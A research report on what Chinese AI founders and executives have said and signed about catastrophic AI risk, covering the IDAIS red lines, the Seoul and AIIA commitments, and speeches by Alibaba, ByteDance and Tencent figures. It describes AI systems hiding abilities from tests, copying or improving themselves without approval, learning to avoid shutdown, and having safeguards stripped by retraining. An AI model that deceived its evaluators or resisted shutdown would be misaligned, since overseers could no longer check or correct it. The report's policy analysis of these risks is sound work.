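Zhang Peng of Zhipu is the only one of the five chief executives known to have signed a warning that AI could threaten humanity's existence. He signed it as an individual in March 2024. Zhipu later joined two voluntary safety pledges, which MiniMax also joined. Moonshot, StepFun and Baichuan joined neither, though a co-founder of StepFun has signed a scientists' warning that AI may escape human control.

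### The red lines of March 2024

Zhang signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came from the group's second meeting, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The signatories warned that unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes." They expected the risks from misuse and loss of control to grow as machines approached or surpassed human intelligence. They compared the task of preventing such a catastrophe to the coordination that helped prevent nuclear war. The same warning from a founder in an interview would be grade 4.

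The signatories proposed that no AI system should be able to do any of the following:

- Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This includes creating a new system of similar or greater ability.
- Take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- Substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
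- Carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

Enforcing the first four lines depends on the fifth, because inspectors find out whether a system can copy itself or design a weapon mainly by testing it, and a system that recognised the tests and hid its abilities would pass.

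To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain size or capability and to make access to global markets depend on meeting common standards. They thought developers should have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, through testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. They also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

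None of this binds Zhipu. Most of the proposals are for governments, and Zhang signed as an individual, alongside mostly scientists, with his job title beside his name. But the proposed burden of proof and budget share would apply to his company. The burden of proof is awkward for him because he later told Xueqiu that developers cannot say exactly why a modern model works. Zhipu could prove little about such a model mathematically, so it would have to rely on tests, which a deceptive system could defeat.

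The other signatories from Chinese industry included Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, and Tian Tian, chief executive of the AI security company RealAI, according to the IDAIS lists. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, met the scientists on the second day, according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). He did not sign, so his attendance shows only that he was willing to hear the argument.

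### Other statements by individuals

Yang Zhilin, Yan Junjie, Jiang Daxin and Wang Xiaochuan are not among the signatories of any of the four IDAIS statements from 2023 to 2025, which IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists in full. Tang Jie signed the Venice statement of September 2024 as Zhipu's chief scientist. Its signatories called AI safety a "global public good" and proposed international agreements for AI emergencies and stronger safety guarantees for advanced systems. Tang wrote his slide about the safety of superintelligence in the same half-year. His signature makes it more likely that he meant the danger scientists discuss at these meetings, rather than just borrowing a fashionable term from OpenAI.

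StepFun co-founder Zhu Yibo signed the Shanghai statement of July 2025. According to *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, which follows AI safety in China, the signatories warned that "advanced future AI systems may deceive humans and escape our control" and that some existing systems had already shown an ability and a tendency to undermine their makers' safety measures. Zhu's signature is evidence of his own views, not Jiang's, but it shows that someone near the top of the company was familiar with the subject.

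Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026) names none of the five founders in its account of the fifth meeting, held in London in April 2026.

The best-known warning about AI risk is a single sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) identifies Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as a signatory. He also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. There is no evidence that any of the five founders signed the extinction statement, but their absence from the signatories is unconfirmed.

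Zhang Peng signed a more demanding statement in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, released it on 22 October. Three weeks earlier, Zhang had told reporters that superintelligence was too vague a concept to put a date on. According to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, the signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably".

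The Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) covers the leaders of eight AI companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu (listed as Z.ai). Of these leaders, only Zhang had signed the statement. The leaders of Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Baichuan were not checked.

Zhang Peng's signature is consistent with Zhipu's aim of building AGI, because a system can match people without surpassing them. But the top level of Zhipu's roadmap, as Zhang Fan described it in 2024, was AI that surpasses humans. Together, the roadmap and the statement imply that Zhipu should stop before that level until the two conditions are met. Neither Zhang Peng nor the company is known to have said that it would.

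### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments apply to companies and include a promise to stop, which no IDAIS statement could impose. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024 with 16 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Zhipu, the only Chinese company. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers approached Chinese firms before the summit, but he does not say which ones.

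MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 7 February 2025, according to MLex (2025). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) counted three Chinese signatories after they joined. Companies had promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February, so the two joined three days before the original deadline.

According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the framework must deal with "severe risks". The central duty works in four steps:

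1. The company sets thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable. It explains how it chose them and gives specific examples.
2. It assesses its models against the thresholds before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also monitors how close they are to crossing one.
3. If a model reaches a threshold, the company applies safeguards and estimates the risk that remains.
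4. It continues to develop and deploy the model only if the remaining risk is below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguards can achieve that, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

Suppose a company decides it would be intolerable for its model to enable someone without scientific training to make a dangerous virus. It could ask volunteers to plan harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty, some with the model and some with only a search engine. If the model helped a great deal, the company could train it to refuse such requests and block suspicious users. It would then hire outsiders to try to get past those safeguards, and if they succeeded easily, it would have to withhold the model.

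The third step is much harder for companies like Zhipu and MiniMax that publish their models' parameters, because they cannot monitor or block people who run a downloaded copy. Users can also retrain a copy to stop refusing harmful requests. The scientists at the London IDAIS meeting judged current safeguards, particularly for open models, to be "fragile and routinely bypassed". To respect its threshold, a company would sometimes have to withhold a model's parameters even though it could safely sell access to the model.

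The commitments also leave the company a lot of discretion. It chooses its own thresholds, with advice from outsiders such as its home government, and it can change its approach later if it publicly explains why. The text never mentions extinction or loss of control, so a company could comply with a framework that covers only weapons and cyberattacks. The duties apply only to "frontier" models, which the signatories defined as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A Chinese company could argue that its models are exempt because they trail the leading American ones. That would be a poor excuse, because a model that can help make a virus is just as dangerous if another model could already do so.

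### The AIIA commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge from the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a trade body. The industry ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), serves as its secretariat. The AIIA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists the signatories by legal name, including Shanghai Xiyu (MiniMax), Beijing Zero One Everything (01.AI), Beijing DeepQuest (DeepSeek) and ByteDance's Volcano Engine. Zhipu, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent also signed. Moonshot, StepFun and Baichuan did not.

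| Subject | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources for managing risk | Appoint a safety leader and specialised teams |
| Limits | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines" |
| If the limit is crossed | Do not develop or deploy unless safeguards reduce the risk enough | Set out how the company identifies and reduces risks |
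| Testing | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | Before each release or update, especially reasoning and uses such as healthcare, finance and law |
| Security | Protect unreleased models from theft and insiders | Detect poisoned training data, encrypt business data, test infrastructure for weaknesses |
| Open models | No specific duty | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Disclosure | Publish a safety framework and report on how it works | Disclose safety measures, and each model's capabilities, limits and risks |
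| Research | Societal risks of frontier models | Frontier risks, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots |

The most important difference is in the second and third rows. In the Seoul commitments, a threshold is a point at which a company has to act, and possibly stop. The Chinese version of the baseline clause calls for companies to set baselines that fit "practical needs" (符合实际需求), but does not require them to publish the baselines or hold back a model that fails to meet them. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI. The AIIA pledge is more detailed than Seoul on data security, which matters to the banks and hospitals that buy Chinese models.

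In one respect the AIIA text was closer than Seoul to the scientists' concerns, because it mentioned uncontrollable elements. CAICT and other institutions released a revised version at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 26 July 2025, which Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reprinted in full. The research clause now refers to the "abuse" of AI in frontier fields and high-risk scenarios, and no longer mentions uncontrollable elements, agents or robots. Loss of control differs from abuse because it can happen even when everyone using a system means well. The revision also added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation.

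Five more companies had signed by then: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms company ZTE, and the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. Moonshot, StepFun and Baichuan still had not signed, according to Concordia AI's list of the additions. The pledge was open to new signatories and required little, so their absence is more noticeable than their absence from Seoul, but it doesn't show that their founders opposed safety measures. Baichuan had already cut back its general models, and none of the three is known to have explained its decision.

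### What the signatories did next

The table combines the signatures with the available evidence of follow-through. The Seoul and AIIA columns reflect the lists as they stood in 2025.

| Company | Individuals who signed IDAIS statements | Seoul | AIIA | Published since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Zhang Peng (Beijing, 2024); Tang Jie (Venice, 2024) | May 2024 | December 2024 | Safety framework; implementation in progress in November 2025 |
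| MiniMax | None | February 2025 | December 2024 | No safety framework known |
| StepFun | Zhu Yibo, co-founder (Shanghai, 2025) | No | No | No pledge to fulfil |
| Moonshot | None | No | No | No pledge to fulfil |
| Baichuan | None | No | No | No pledge to fulfil |
| 01.AI | None | February 2025 | December 2024 | No safety framework known |
| DeepSeek | None | No | December 2024 | General practices shared through CAICT |
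| ByteDance | Li Hang, head of research (Beijing, 2024) | No | December 2024, through Volcano Engine | General practices shared through CAICT |
| Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent | None | No | December 2024 | General practices shared through CAICT |

Accounts of Zhipu's record differ. In October 2025, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. A month later, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) listed Zhipu's framework as published and its implementation as in progress. Both can be right, because publishing a framework without fully implementing it does not fulfill the pledge. The institute gave OpenAI the same rating and judged that Anthropic and xAI had substantially implemented their frameworks. The rating does not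 show which thresholds Zhipu set or whether any would make it hold back a model.

The main evidence on MiniMax is the judgement by Elmgren and colleagues. Two MiniMax employees helped write the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, along with people from universities and other companies. Their work contributed to the discussion, but it is not what MiniMax promised in Seoul.

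CAICT followed up on the AIIA pledge by asking signatories to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as references. In July it published 43 common practices on a website. Concordia AI found them "relatively generic" and of little use for learning what any one company does. Elmgren and colleagues noted that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of commitments. A reader disputed this in a comment on their article, saying that the second round was only a plan for future work and that DeepSeek had already reported on its progress.

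There is little evidence from 2026. The scaling constraints in Tang's July letter resemble the Seoul approach, but The Standard's account of the letter mentions no thresholds. The London IDAIS signatories wanted limits on dangerous cyber capabilities to be legally binding and not depend on "voluntary commitments alone".

### How much a signature shows

Zhang Peng signed much stronger statements than he made himself. His own most serious remark was grade 1 and included a mild denial of a larger crisis, but he signed a text that would be grade 4. Signing a joint statement is easier than raising extinction in an interview, because a signer can rely on the authority of Hinton and several other Turing Award winners, while an interviewee has to explain and defend the idea himself and might see it in the next day's headlines. Zhang may therefore have had concerns he preferred not to volunteer. He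 signed two statements 19 months apart, which is harder to dismiss as a courtesy than signing one would be.

Zhang's signature on the call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025, when no other leader the institute checked had signed, is much better evidence of serious worry about losing control of AI than Zhipu's or MiniMax's place among the 17 AIIA companies. An unworried executive would probably be much less likely to sign that call than an industry pledge with government backing. In an invented example, a given executive has a 20% chance of being seriously worried before signing anything. If half of worried executives and 5% of unworried ones would sign the call, a signature raises that chance to about 71%. If 90% of worried executives and 80% of unworried ones would sign the pledge, a signature raises it to only about 22%.

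The AIIA pledge is also weak evidence of what the companies believed, because they had practical reasons to sign. Singer points out that the industry ministry guides the alliance, and that an earlier, similar pledge led to Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that expected the commitments to become law would lose little by accepting them early.

Even an individual who signs a statement may not agree with all of it. Someone who wants more international cooperation, for example, might sign despite finding the opening warning exaggerated. No interviewer is known to have asked Zhang why he signed either statement, or how he reconciles them with building ever more capable models. If Zhipu's framework names the capability at which the company would stop, that could partly answer the second question.

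## What did the leaders of larger and rival Chinese companies say?

On 24 September 2025, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told the company's annual Apsara Conference in Hangzhou that AI would surpass human intelligence and go on improving itself. He asked how people would coexist with such a system and answered that Alibaba was optimistic. In the fullest English translation of the speech, Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, he names no way such a system could do harm.

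Alibaba is a useful comparison with the five startups because, unlike them, it did not set out to build AGI. It began as a website that helped Chinese manufacturers find foreign buyers, and later added shopping, payments and cloud computing. It now also develops Qwen, a family of models that anyone can download. However, the evidence from ByteDance and Tencent comes from their own researchers, and the comparison includes nobody who runs Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, DeepSeek or 01.AI, so it can't show whether Wu is typical of his peers.

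### Superintelligence as Alibaba's goal

In February 2025 Wu had announced a strategic turn towards AGI, according to The Exchange Asia's *Jack Ma*. By September he thought AGI, which he defined as a system with general cognitive abilities like a person's, was inevitable and only a beginning. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would come next. He included the capacity for "self-iteration", or repeatedly improving itself, in his definition of ASI, and expected AI to reach it in three stages:

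1. AI learns from people. Large models absorb the knowledge that the internet has put into text, and learn to converse and reason.
2. AI assists people. People set the goals, and the model breaks each one into steps, writes code, and uses software and physical devices to carry them out. Wu said the industry had reached this stage.
3. AI surpasses people. It learns from raw data about the physical world and improves its own design.

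Accounts differ on whether Alibaba itself aims to build ASI. Li Wenyao's *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争*, on the news site Huanqiu, reports that Alibaba's "ultimate goal" (终极目标) is an ASI that can improve itself and surpass humans in every respect. Neither English translation of the speech contains that phrase. In them, Wu said that AI would move towards ASI and that Alibaba's investment in data centres would help the industry "welcome the era of ASI". He used the word "goal" about AGI, whose purpose was to free people from 80% of their routine work. The speech is firm evidence that Wu expected ASI but weaker evidence that Alibaba aims to build it, because a company can expect superintelligence and sell the computing it needs without promising to build it.

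Alibaba's English account of the conference for its customers, published five days after the speech, is weaker still and does not mention superintelligence (Alibaba, 2025). It quotes Wu only on computing, the investment plan and open models. It discusses security only as protection from hackers, reporting that five AI agents had raised the accuracy of investigations into suspected attacks from 59% to 74%. This is the narrower meaning of anquan. Neither the account nor the speech deals with the safety of a system more intelligent than its makers.

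Wu returned to the three stages at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 7 November. Zhang Xinyue (2025), in *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud*, lists them as the emergence of intelligence, AGI and ASI, and reports Wu as saying that the industry was entering the second. Wu or the reporter had probably renamed the stage in which AI uses tools, though the report could also mean that Wu thought AGI, which he had called inevitable six weeks earlier, was now arriving. In both speeches, Wu placed the industry in the second stage and superintelligence in the third, so his forecast had not changed.

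Afra, who writes about Chinese technology, argued in a guest column for ChinaTalk that no major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence before Alibaba. Tang Jie had put the word on his slides a year earlier, but his company, Zhipu, was a startup. Afra thought Wu meant it, partly because he had seldom spoken in public. In its introduction to the column, ChinaTalk agreed that he seemed sincere but thought Alibaba's rising share price explained the new message better. Both can be true, and neither is much evidence about the danger of superintelligence, though Wu had more reason to worry about it if he was sincere.

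### A model that trains itself

Wu described the third stage in more detail than any of the five founders described self-improvement. Its first requirement is better data. He said AI had advanced fastest in writing, mathematics and programming because people had already put everything relevant into text. In other fields it has to rely on summaries. A car company's chief executive, for example, plans next year's model from customer surveys and meetings, and an AI that saw only the surveys would be no better informed. Wu argued that an AI with direct access to all the data the vehicles produce could design a far better car, because it would find patterns "beyond human cognition".

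Engineers could still drive the car and crash it into a wall, so they could judge the result without understanding the patterns. But many decisions can't be tested beforehand. If an AI recommended reorganising a city's hospitals because of a pattern no doctor could follow, officials would learn whether the advice was right only after following it. The difficulty behind superalignment is therefore inherent in what Wu wanted from the third stage.

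The second requirement is self-learning. Wu expected models to build their own training infrastructure, improve the flow of data and upgrade their own architecture, the basic design of the network. They would also learn continuously from use. "Every interaction will act as fine-tuning", he said, meaning that each would slightly change the model's parameters.

Wu's plan is closer than Yang Zhilin's to what the IDAIS scientists wanted to forbid. Yang wanted models to write their own training examples, but engineers could still decide whether to use the result. Wu's models would take over the engineers' work, and he didn't say whether anyone would give them permission. He mentioned people setting goals only when describing the second stage. In the third, the models correct their own biases.

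Continuous learning can be combined with human approval. If a company's model holds a million conversations on Monday and each one immediately changes its parameters, customers on Tuesday use a model that nobody has tested. The company could instead save the conversations, train a new version on them at the end of the month, test it, and keep the old version in case the new one fails. It would then have a point at which to stop, but would learn more slowly than a rival that skipped the test. Wu did not discuss how long to wait, which is a safety decision as well as a commercial one.

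His plans for distributing models would make the wait harder to enforce. He wanted models to run on every kind of device, remember what they had done there and update themselves. A model on a factory robot would then learn different things from one on a phone, so the company would no longer have one current version to test. Alibaba had by then published more than 300 models, and other developers had made over 170,000 variants of them. Most are minor adaptations that don't need individual testing, but variants that could improve themselves would.

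Although models would be open, computing might be concentrated. Wu predicted that the world might have only five or six cloud platforms able to meet demand, that AI would replace energy as the most important commodity, and that agents and robots might outnumber people. Concentration would make control easier, since a handful of operators could cut off a dangerous system. But every factory and household would depend on the same few platforms, and an operator might hesitate to switch off a system that thousands of hospitals were using, which would also be a loss of control even if the system did not resist.

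### "How will we coexist?"

Near the end of the speech, Wu asked how people would coexist with an intelligence beyond their own. He raised the subject unprompted, whereas Yang avoided it even when an interviewer brought it up. But Wu's answer was about productivity. He said a programmer could already give one instruction in the evening and have a working system by morning, and that one day each person might have the equivalent of 100 GPUs, the chips that run AI, constantly working for them. Ten hours of work, he said, might produce ten or a hundred times as much as before. He added that earlier revolutions in productivity had always created new demands, and that humanity would become stronger than ever.

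All of this assumes that the AI does what people ask. A person with 100 obedient processors is more powerful than one without them, but the dispute is about whether superintelligence will obey. Wu's programmer example is also weak evidence about the third stage, because today's coding tools belong to the second. With these tools, people give the instructions, and most can still tell whether the program works.

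The two translations differ on an important point. In Geopolitechs' version, once AI crosses the "singularity", the point at which progress runs away, humanity "will effectively press the 'accelerator'". In the shorter version that ChinaTalk published with Afra's column, humanity "will feel the acceleration of history itself". The first wording suggests that people are in control, while the second suggests that they may not be, so it would be unwise to judge Wu's views by either phrase. ChinaTalk's version also omits the question about coexistence and the statement of optimism, so someone who read only that version would not know that Wu had raised the subject of coexistence.

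Wu's speech is grade 0 on the scale. The only drawbacks of AI he mentioned were slow responses, poor memory and inadequate privacy when using models over the internet, which he presented as technical limits that better products would remove. Afra thought the speech borrowed from Silicon Valley's "apocalyptic optimism". Wu talked about the singularity, interstellar travel and cures for disease, but left out the warnings that some American executives attach to them.

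### Joe Tsai and Jack Ma

Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, talked about AI differently from Wu and is better known for a financial warning. At an investment conference in Hong Kong on 25 March 2025, he said a bubble might be forming in American data centres (Meyer, 2025, *Alibaba’s chair issues ‘bubble’ warning about U.S. AI investments*). The remark is grade 0 because the danger was to investors. On another occasion, according to Alibaba, he said people would have to understand the limits of human intelligence before they could define AGI, since they cannot measure a machine against a brain whose capacity they do not know. If he is right, Wu's claim that AGI is inevitable is hard to test.

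Tsai's longest recorded discussion of AI is a conversation with students at Stanford, which the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published with a full transcript on 20 March. He said that "a lot of philosophical pursuit of AGI" was driving demand for computing, and that companies should invest according to what their customers would need. He told the students that Alibaba's mission was still "to make it easy to do business anywhere", as it had been when Jack Ma pitched the company to Californian investors. Six months after the superintelligence speech, Alibaba's chairman did not describe building AGI as the company's purpose, whereas Zhang Peng said AGI had been Zhipu's goal from its first day.

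Tsai argued that the country where the most people use AI will win. He came closest to discussing catastrophe when he said he disliked the term "diffusion" and would have preferred "proliferation", except that it makes people think of nuclear weapons. The IDAIS scientists had drawn the nuclear comparison deliberately, to argue for coordination between governments. Tsai compared AI to electricity, water and air, and asked whether anyone could imagine a country denying another something essential to life. He accepted that armies might seek supremacy through AI, but thought that concern should stay within the military field while the technology spread everywhere else.

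That separation is difficult to maintain with open models. A person who downloads a model to write software can use the same copy to look for weaknesses in someone else's. Water has no comparable second use. Qwen had more than 700 million downloads by the time of the interview, so Alibaba could not separate civilian users from military ones even if it wanted to. The comparison with water also implies that nobody will be able to turn AI off if it becomes essential to life, which Tsai did not mention. His remarks are grade 0. Neither the interviewer nor the students who questioned him asked about safety.

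Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, no longer runs the company but still has great influence there. Fortune (2025) reported that on a rare visit to the Hangzhou campus on 10 April 2025, he told employees that AI should serve people and protect their livelihoods, not replace them. He said engineers were trying to make machines understand humans and "do things we can't", not to make them more like humans. He also said technologists were responsible for making sure AI understands and supports people.

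Ma's last point describes the aim of alignment without using the word. He could have meant that developers must give powerful systems goals that suit humanity, or only that Alibaba should build helpful products. The remark gets grade 1, the lower of the grades it fits, because the harm he had in mind was job losses. It still puts a duty on developers, unlike Wu's speech. Ma had also told the staff that technology was not only about conquering the stars, five months before Wu promised interstellar travel.

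### Li Hang of ByteDance

A staff scientist might speak more freely than a chief executive, who speaks for the company and its share price. Li Hang, then head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is a good test of this because he had signed the IDAIS statement on red lines in March 2024. Later that month he joined a panel in Beijing organised by The Intellectual, a non-profit that publishes on science. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024), by a pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor, provides most of the discussion in English. The translation is largely by machine, so it is reliable for which topics came up but less reliable for individual words.

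The other two speakers were Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the government, and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. Both had attended the IDAIS meeting too. The biologist Zhou Zhonghe moderated. Xue Lan asked the other two how to judge whether companies should publish their models. Li Hang said the market leader never would, while the third or fourth company might do so to gain an advantage. Zhou then asked how publishing them would affect security. Li Hang repeated that companies like Meta publish models for commercial reasons, and he mentioned no risk.

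Zhang Hongjiang thought that any model should have to pass a safety certification before release. He had heard at a private meeting that 95% of research and development spending on nuclear power equipment goes into safety. He believed the figure but gave no source for it. He asked whether the share for AI shouldn't be 10% or 15%, "because this technology may also lead to human extinction". He made this grade 4 remark to a public audience in Beijing. The share he proposed was modest compared with the IDAIS statement, which called for at least 33%.

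Yang Zhilin's confidence that larger models would keep improving does not by itself explain why he did not talk about danger, because Zhang Hongjiang shared that confidence. Zhang told the audience to read a recent interview in which Yang explained it, and thought anyone who expected the approach to hit its limits soon had probably never worked on large models. Zhang wanted more money spent on safety, partly because he believed the systems would become extremely capable.

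Li Hang returned to the subject only near the end, when an audience member asked about Sam Altman's plan to raise US$7 trillion for chips. He said that governments should supervise closed models to some degree, and that companies should take responsibility and "do the right thing" (grade 1). He did not explain why he singled out closed models. It may be because regulators can inspect a closed model on its owner's servers, while copies of a published one are on thousands of machines.

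He did explain why he thought machines would remain different from people. He said AI could do almost any task that someone could define, supply data for and evaluate, and might one day beat people at most jobs. But he called emotion, creativity and free will phenomena of life rather than tasks, and did not expect AI to match people's imagination within ten or twenty years. Someone who believes this may feel safe, since a machine without free will seems unlikely to rebel.

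Hinton's warning about shutdown does not depend on free will, though, because ordinary training on long tasks could teach a system to avoid being switched off. Li Hang's own rule, that AI masters whatever people can evaluate, suggests that it will master such tasks much sooner than it learns to respect human wishes, which are hard to evaluate. Zhang Hongjiang objected to another part of the argument, saying that an emotion might work like the reward in an AI system's training and that a model with enough data could learn it.

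Li Hang's case does not support the idea that company scientists say more in public than their bosses. Like Zhang Peng, he signed a text much graver than anything he is known to have said aloud. When asked about Sora, OpenAI's video generator, he said that ByteDance's own system had been among the best until Sora appeared, and that his first feeling was that they needed to move quickly.

### A Tencent researcher's case against alignment

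In 2026 Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at Tencent's in-house think tank, the Tencent Research Institute, published an essay arguing that value alignment, which he had defended two years earlier, is a "pseudo-concept". He wrote it in Chinese, and the blogger Zilan Qian published a translation. The essay is the most developed argument about alignment by anyone at these companies, but it does not show what Pony Ma, Tencent's chief executive, thinks.

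Wang Huanchao makes three objections to AI alignment. First, values conflict and cannot be reduced to a single measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, so nobody can define what a model should be aligned to. Second, nobody speaks for humanity, so when an American company writes rules for its chatbot, a few employees choose between rival ideas of fairness on everyone's behalf. He calls this "value ghostwriting". Third, people and AI influence each other, and those who write with AI for years begin to write and judge as it does. He concludes that much alignment work is theatre, like airport checks that reassure passengers without stopping terrorists. He would replace it with public deliberation by everyone affected.

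He supports this with statistics that he credits to several universities without naming the papers, so readers can judge the argument only by its reasoning. The second objection is a fair criticism of any company that claims to speak for humanity, and publishing who wrote a model's rules, as he recommends, would be an easy improvement.

His case is much weaker against alignment when it means keeping AI under human control. People who disagree about fairness, religion and the state can all want a machine to stop when they tell it to. Deliberation also depends on such control, because people who change their minds about what AI should do must still be able to change the AI.

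He also takes the end of OpenAI's superalignment team as a sign that the problem cannot be solved. But OpenAI had promised the team four years and 20% of its computing power, and closed it after ten months, which is poor evidence that the goal was impossible. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, gave a different reason when he resigned, saying that safety had come second to "shiny products".

Wang Huanchao wants to remove the words "AGI" and "superintelligence" from public debate because he says they distract from present harms by drawing attention to something that "may never arrive". This is a hedged denial, and the rest of the essay is grade 1. He describes the thought experiment in which a superintelligence turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips, but only to illustrate other people's fear. Qian, who agreed with much of the essay, answered the point about distraction in a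 footnote: policy takes so long to make that it has to anticipate capabilities as well as respond to them.

### Warnings from people who sell protection

Wang Huanchao suspects that a focus on safety is good for business. He points out that Safe Superintelligence, the company that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever started in 2024, reached a valuation of US$32 billion without releasing a product. The suspicion applies more directly to Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, whose customers pay for protection. Zhou has a commercial reason to stress danger, so a warning from him is weaker evidence of private worry than the same warning from someone who loses money by giving it.

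A security company gains when customers fear hackers, leaked data and chatbots that strangers can trick, because it can sell a remedy for each. It gains little by telling a bank that AI may end the human race, because it has no product that would help. This incentive should produce many grade 1 remarks and few at grade 4. Companies that test AI models are an exception. Tian Tian of RealAI signed the red lines statement, which demands that developers show their systems are safe. Meeting that demand would create work for firms like his.

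None of this makes such a warning false. People who sell security may exaggerate threats, but they also see more of them than most people do. Wu had a commercial reason to be optimistic, because Alibaba sells the computing power that superintelligence would need and was asking investors to accept 380 billion yuan of spending on it over three years. His optimism therefore needs discounting too if Zhou's warnings do.

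The table lists the dated remarks by people at these companies, with Zhang Hongjiang included as a contrast from outside them.

| Speaker | Date | Venue | Most serious remark | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li Hang, head of research, ByteDance | Late March 2024 | Panel of The Intellectual, Beijing | Governments should supervise closed models | 1 |
| Zhang Hongjiang, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Late March 2024 | The same panel | AI may lead to human extinction | 4 |
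| Joe Tsai, chairman, Alibaba | 25 March 2025 | HSBC Global Investment Summit, Hong Kong | American data centres may be a bubble | 0 |
| Jack Ma, co-founder, Alibaba | 10 April 2025 | Talk to staff, Hangzhou | AI should not replace people | 1 |
| Eddie Wu, chief executive, Alibaba | 24 September 2025 | Apsara Conference, Hangzhou | Optimistic about coexisting with superintelligence | 0 |
| Eddie Wu | 7 November 2025 | World Internet Conference, Wuzhen | The second of three stages towards superintelligence has begun | 0 |
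| Joe Tsai | Published 20 March 2026 | Stanford Graduate School of Business | AI should spread as freely as water and air | 0 |
| Wang Huanchao, senior researcher, Tencent | 2026 | Essay | Present risks are real; superintelligence may never arrive | 1, with a hedged denial |

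## How did officials, investors and audiences affect what founders said?

A founder who never mentions loss of control may not be worried about it, or he may be worried but keep quiet because of officials, investors or audiences. Showing that they influenced him requires evidence that he spoke differently after his circumstances changed or to different groups, not just that he depended on them. Few of the startups' leaders left enough remarks to compare, and the best evidence concerns Tang Jie of Zhipu.

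### How to read a public statement in China

Chinese executives and scientists speak within limits that the Communist Party sets but does not always spell out. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says that politically astute people avoid contradicting official guidelines, and that prominent people sometimes repeat a message because they have been told to. But where the leadership has not settled its view, experts have "considerable leeway", so what they choose to say is some evidence of what they think.

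The author doubts that Chinese warnings about AI are a show for foreigners, as foreign readers sometimes suspect, because most of the speeches in question were given in Chinese to audiences in China, and nobody promoted them abroad. Vanity seems more likely to have distorted what experts said. Some may want to be seen among the world's far-sighted technologists, and the author suspects this most of people who took up the subject recently and have little of substance to say.

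Huang Tiejun's case shows how much room there was to take public positions on AI risk. He chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, and kept that post after signing the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. In 2025 he argued instead for faster work on defences, saying that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is sharp.

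Founders have less freedom than professors in one respect, because their companies have to register chatbots with the cyberspace regulator. They can also benefit from repeating its concerns. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that technology and policy circles are "quite intertwined" in Chinese cities, and that this might make their views on policy more coherent. If officials strongly influenced what founders said about danger, founders should have started talking about loss of control soon after officials did.

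### When officials raised loss of control

Chinese officials raised the risks of AI early in this period. According to MIRI, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in July 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. A year later, the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee, passed a resolution that linked AI safety with national security.

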